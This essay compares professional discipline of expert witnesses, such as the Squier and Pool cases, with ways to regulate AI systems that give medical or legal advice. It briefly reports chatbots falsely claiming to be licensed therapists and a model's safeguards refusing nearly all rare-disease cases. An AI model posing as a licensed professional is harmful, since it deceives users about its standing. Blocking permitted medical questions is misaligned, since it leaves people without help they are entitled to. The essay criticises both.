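Richard Pool was a psychiatrist registered as a specialist in learning disability. In 2011 he assessed a paramedic with a personality disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder for her regulator, and reported that she was unfit to practise. She objected that he was not an expert, and the regulator's panel refused to admit his evidence. She then complained to the GMC, according to the High Court's judgment in *Dr Richard Pool v General Medical Council* (2014).

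The GMC panel accepted that Pool had treated women with the same diagnoses for years in secure hospitals. But he lacked experience with patients living in the community and with judging how well they could do their jobs. A hospital could similarly take an AI system beyond its tested competence by testing it on inpatients and then using it in a family doctor's surgery, even for the same conditions.

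The panel suspended Pool from all medical work for three months. In November 2014 the High Court upheld the finding that he was not an expert in general adult psychiatry, but it overturned the suspension. Nobody had criticised his treatment of patients, and the panel hadn't explained why it couldn't just bar him from giving expert evidence at fitness-to-practise hearings. The court instead ordered him not to accept instructions as an expert witness for three months, as Thompson (2014), in *Case Update*, reports. (Thompson's law firm had hired Pool for the paramedic's case.)

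### Waney Squier and the imprecise boundary

Waney Squier examined babies' brains at a hospital in Oxford and testified in cases where prosecutors or local authorities suspected that someone had shaken a baby. Most specialists consider the combination of bleeding around the brain, bleeding in the retina and abnormal brain function strong evidence of abuse. Squier shared that view until about 2002 and then came to doubt it.

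A police agency complained about Squier in April 2010, and a tribunal struck her off in March 2016. In *Squier v General Medical Council* (2016), Mr Justice Mitting of the High Court reviewed the tribunal's findings one by one and found serious mistakes. The tribunal had attributed testimony to her in one case that came from another case. Its legal adviser had also told her that silence would not count against her, but after she declined to answer questions about a claim, the tribunal called her a liar over it.

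Mitting thought it would have been better if the tribunal had acknowledged how hard it is to say where a neuropathologist's competence ends. Almost any specialist who explains why they accept or doubt the three signs has to discuss findings from other fields. The line between doing that properly and trespassing was "imprecise and difficult to identify in any particular case". He therefore looked closely at what she had said each time:

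| Subject | What Squier did | Mitting's view |
|---|---|---|
| Forces in a short fall (jury trial, 2009) | Explained the research at length, then said under cross-examination that it wasn't her area | Outside her competence |
| Bleeding in the eye (family court, 2008) | Commented when a lawyer pressed her, twice denied expertise and deferred to the eye specialists | Outside her field only in a literal sense |
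| How long a child can seem well after a fatal injury (family court, 2010) | Repeatedly deferred to other experts | Not outside her competence |
| Choking as the cause of a baby's collapse (family court, 2009) | Stated it as fact although no other expert supported it | Outside her competence, but not misleading, because she did it openly |

In a 2008 report Squier had also written that she was not qualified to assess the research on falls, while using it to support her theory. A disclaimer protected her when she deferred to someone better qualified, but did little good when she argued the point anyway. At the jury trial it probably came too late. Lawyers share some of the blame. When Squier told one prosecutor that his question was for a children's doctor or a radiologist, he replied, "But you are a mother, a parent."

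Her most serious fault was citing papers for details that helped her case while leaving out conclusions that didn't. She once cited two papers as reporting well-described cases of babies who had choked, but in both cases the father had also shaken the baby hard. Mitting found that she had deliberately misled courts in this way, but he accepted that she sincerely held her views, and he set aside the finding of dishonesty.

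Mitting restored Squier to the register but barred her from giving expert evidence in criminal, family and civil courts for three years. She could still testify to coroners, according to *Squier v GMC (2016) EWHC 2739* by QEB Hollis Whiteman, the barristers' chambers that represented the GMC.

### Protecting the public or silencing a minority

Squier's supporters saw the case as an attack on an unpopular scientific opinion. The Justice Gap reports that they compared the GMC to "a modern inquisition". An open letter to the *British Medical Journal* said that patients were losing her contribution to the study of the developing brain. Smith Forensic (2016), a blog, says two other sceptics of shaken baby syndrome also stopped giving evidence. If defendants can't find an expert to question the majority view, courts may convict people on evidence that nobody has properly challenged.

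Defenders of the process reply that the tribunal judged how she testified. 2 Hare Court (2016), a barristers' chambers, stresses that the charges concerned the proper limits of expert evidence, not her stance on the syndrome. Mitting's judgment supports this, since he didn't decide whether the majority was right. A supporter of the majority who misdescribed papers would have broken the same duty.

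Both views can be right, because a fair rule can still silence one side in court if only that side's experts attract complaints. The GMC had also struck off Meadow, a prosecution witness, so it wasn't punishing only defence experts, but two cases can't rule out a bias. A better test would be to sample reports from experts on both sides, hide their conclusions where possible, and check the citations and claims of competence. No such comparison appears to exist.

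AI regulators could create a similar problem if they penalised every answer that departed from mainstream advice. Developers would then train models to repeat the majority view, even where the evidence for it is weak. Regulators could instead ask whether anyone had tested the system on that kind of question and whether its sources supported its answer.

### Lawsuits and professional associations

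Clients can also sue experts whose negligence harms them. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), a man hurt in a road accident had hired a psychologist, who diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. She and the other side's psychiatrist then signed a joint statement that her client didn't have the disorder and had been deceitful. He said the statement was wrong and had forced him to settle for much less money. The UK Supreme Court ruled by five to two that he could sue her for negligence, and abolished experts' immunity from such claims.

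The majority saw no conflict between serving a client carefully and telling the court the truth. They found no evidence that removing immunity would stop experts from testifying. Lord Collins noted that the risk of professional discipline hadn't stopped experts so far, according to Kingsley Napley. The two dissenters feared that disappointed clients would bring worthless claims and wanted Parliament to decide.

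The ruling hasn't led to the feared surge in clients suing their experts. The Expert Witness Institute's *What really happens when your client sues you* calls such claims "extremely rare", and Hailsham Chambers' *Radia v Marks [2022] EWHC 145 (QB)* says there are relatively few reported cases, though neither gives a count. The ruling mainly helps people whose own expert was careless, so Clark couldn't have used it against Meadow, who was the prosecution's expert.

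Courts can also order experts to pay legal costs, but courts too can misjudge where an expert's competence ends. In 2021 a judge ordered a dentist, Chris Mercier, to pay about £50,000, partly because the judge found he had given an opinion outside his expertise. The High Court overturned the order and held that he had stayed within his expertise, the Law Gazette reports.

In the United States, professional associations sometimes discipline members for their testimony. Donald Austin, a neurosurgeon, testified for a patient that a nerve injury could only have come from a surgeon's carelessness, and said that most neurosurgeons would agree. He had performed the operation 25 to 30 times, while the surgeon he criticised had performed it about 700 times. The American Association of Neurological Surgeons suspended him for six months.

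Austin sued and lost in 2001. He argued that the association acted only against members who testified for patients. Every complaint until then had been against such a member, but the court found this unsurprising, since neurosurgeons rarely complain about someone who defends a colleague. That explanation clears the association of bad faith, but the burden still falls on those who testify for patients. AANS Neurosurgeon's *Medical Expert Witness Testimony and the Need for Professional Self Regulation* replies that the association's rules apply equally to both sides.

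The AANS heard only 29 cases between 1983 and the start of 2003, 24 of them about testimony, according to Healio (2003). It imposed sanctions in 19 of the 29: 11 letters of censure, seven suspensions and one expulsion. AANS Neurosurgeon's undated *Case Review Understanding the Role of the AANS Professional Conduct Committee* gives an average of two hearings a year. An association also can't stop anyone from testifying. Austin kept testifying, though his income from it fell by about two-thirds.

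### Deterring the companies behind an AI system

A sanction can deter an expert from repeating a fault, remove them from the work, correct them or warn other people. Deterrence works on people who care about their income and reputation. A language model has no licence to lose, so a penalty has to change what its developer or deployer does.

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In February 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, tell past subscribers about the limits of its legal services, and have evidence before claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer. DoNotPay did not admit wrongdoing.

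Whether such a penalty deters others depends on how likely it is. If a company gains *G* from a false claim and faces a penalty *F* with probability *q*, the expected penalty outweighs the gain only when *qF* > *G*. At a 10% chance of being caught, a $193,000 penalty would deter only companies that expected to gain less than $19,300, though the bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

Lawsuits could cost companies much more. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She alleged, among other things, that some characters had posed as licensed psychotherapists. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was liable.

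Deployers can't easily blame the software either. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about a refund. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

Deterrence can also go too far. If paediatricians avoid child-abuse cases for fear of complaints, children lose their help. An AI company can similarly protect itself by blocking a whole subject. In one test, for example, Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked nearly all of the rare-disease cases. A regulator that counts only harmful answers will push companies towards such blocking, so it should also count needless refusals.

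### Removing and correcting every copy at once

Striking off a doctor stops one person. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off a faulty function for every user within minutes, without waiting for a tribunal. But until then, every user is exposed to the fault. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same blood-pressure assistant, and it gives bad advice to one transplant patient at each hospital every day. If removing it took almost six years, as striking off Squier did, it would give bad advice about 436,000 times first.

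AI oversight therefore needs something like the GMC's interim orders, which restrict a doctor before anyone has decided the facts. Tribunals considered 350 such cases in 2025. They suspended 55 doctors, put conditions on 229 and made no order in 66. The equivalent would be to stop the assistant from answering transplant patients as soon as a credible report arrived, and to restore the function if the report proved wrong. The threshold for stopping software can be lower, because the company loses some revenue during a temporary stop, while a doctor under interim suspension can lose months of work and their reputation.

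Pool's case is a good guide to how far a restriction should go. The problem lay in one kind of expert work, so the court restricted that work and let him keep treating patients. California's DMV did the same in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but not from other roads.

A removal can be too narrow, though. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI search summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for a patient's age or sex. Google removed the summaries for two such questions, but the newspaper found that slightly different wordings still produced them. The fault affected a whole category of patients and tests, beyond the two questions. A deployer should define the category first, then check that reworded questions no longer produce the faulty answers.

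Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't take it back or make them install a correction. A regulator can still order each deployer to stop using the model, but it has to find them all first.

Correcting a model is also harder than removing a function. After the GMC and a doctor agree on retraining, someone can watch the doctor work. A developer can retrain a model and deliver the new version to everyone overnight, but it may fail at something else or repeat the original failure, as happened after Waymo's fix for closed freeway lanes. Before restoring the function, the deployer should therefore rerun stored cases and also test reworded or altered versions of those that went wrong.

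### Warning other users

A warning matters because the same fault may have affected other people. After Clark's release, the Attorney General reviewed 297 convictions for killing an infant and identified 28 that raised concerns. An AI deployer with complete logs could search them for similar faults in an afternoon.

Warning other deployers is harder because dozens of products with different names can use the same model. If a hospital finds that its assistant gives transplant patients bad advice, a notice about that assistant won't alert a pharmacy whose chatbot uses the same model. The notice has to identify the underlying model and version, the kind of question the assistant answered badly, and whether the fault came from the model or from something the hospital added. Companies have little reason to publish this voluntarily, because it would show customers and lawyers where to look for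 faults.

### Who would complain

Clark's father, the paramedic and the surgeon whom Austin criticised all knew what the expert had said, and each had a strong reason to attack it because the evidence had harmed them or someone close to them. A patient who asks a chatbot a question usually has no such reason to attack the answer.

False claims to hold a licence are much easier to spot than bad advice. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state officials to investigate "therapist" chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms, some of which had claimed to be licensed. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation into both companies that August. Anyone can ask a chatbot about its qualifications, but judging its advice takes a clinician and often the patient's records. So regulators who wait for complaints will probably catch more chatbots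 that pose as doctors than chatbots that give bad medical advice without claiming to be doctors.

When an AI system assesses people for someone else, their position is more like the paramedic's. A worker whose insurer uses a program to decide that they are fit to return to work has every reason to object, if they know a program was involved and can see its report. The paramedic could challenge Pool's competence because she had both his report and a hearing. Showing people the AI's assessment and telling them what kinds of cases it has been tested on would let them challenge its competence in the same way.

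For ordinary questions, a regulator should also accept complaints from people who weren't harmed, such as a pharmacist who notices odd advice or a researcher who finds a fault by testing. Utah's medical board objected to AI prescription renewals without waiting for a patient to be injured. Anyone who complains should be able to attach the conversation and the model version, because the deployer may not be able to reproduce the answer without them.
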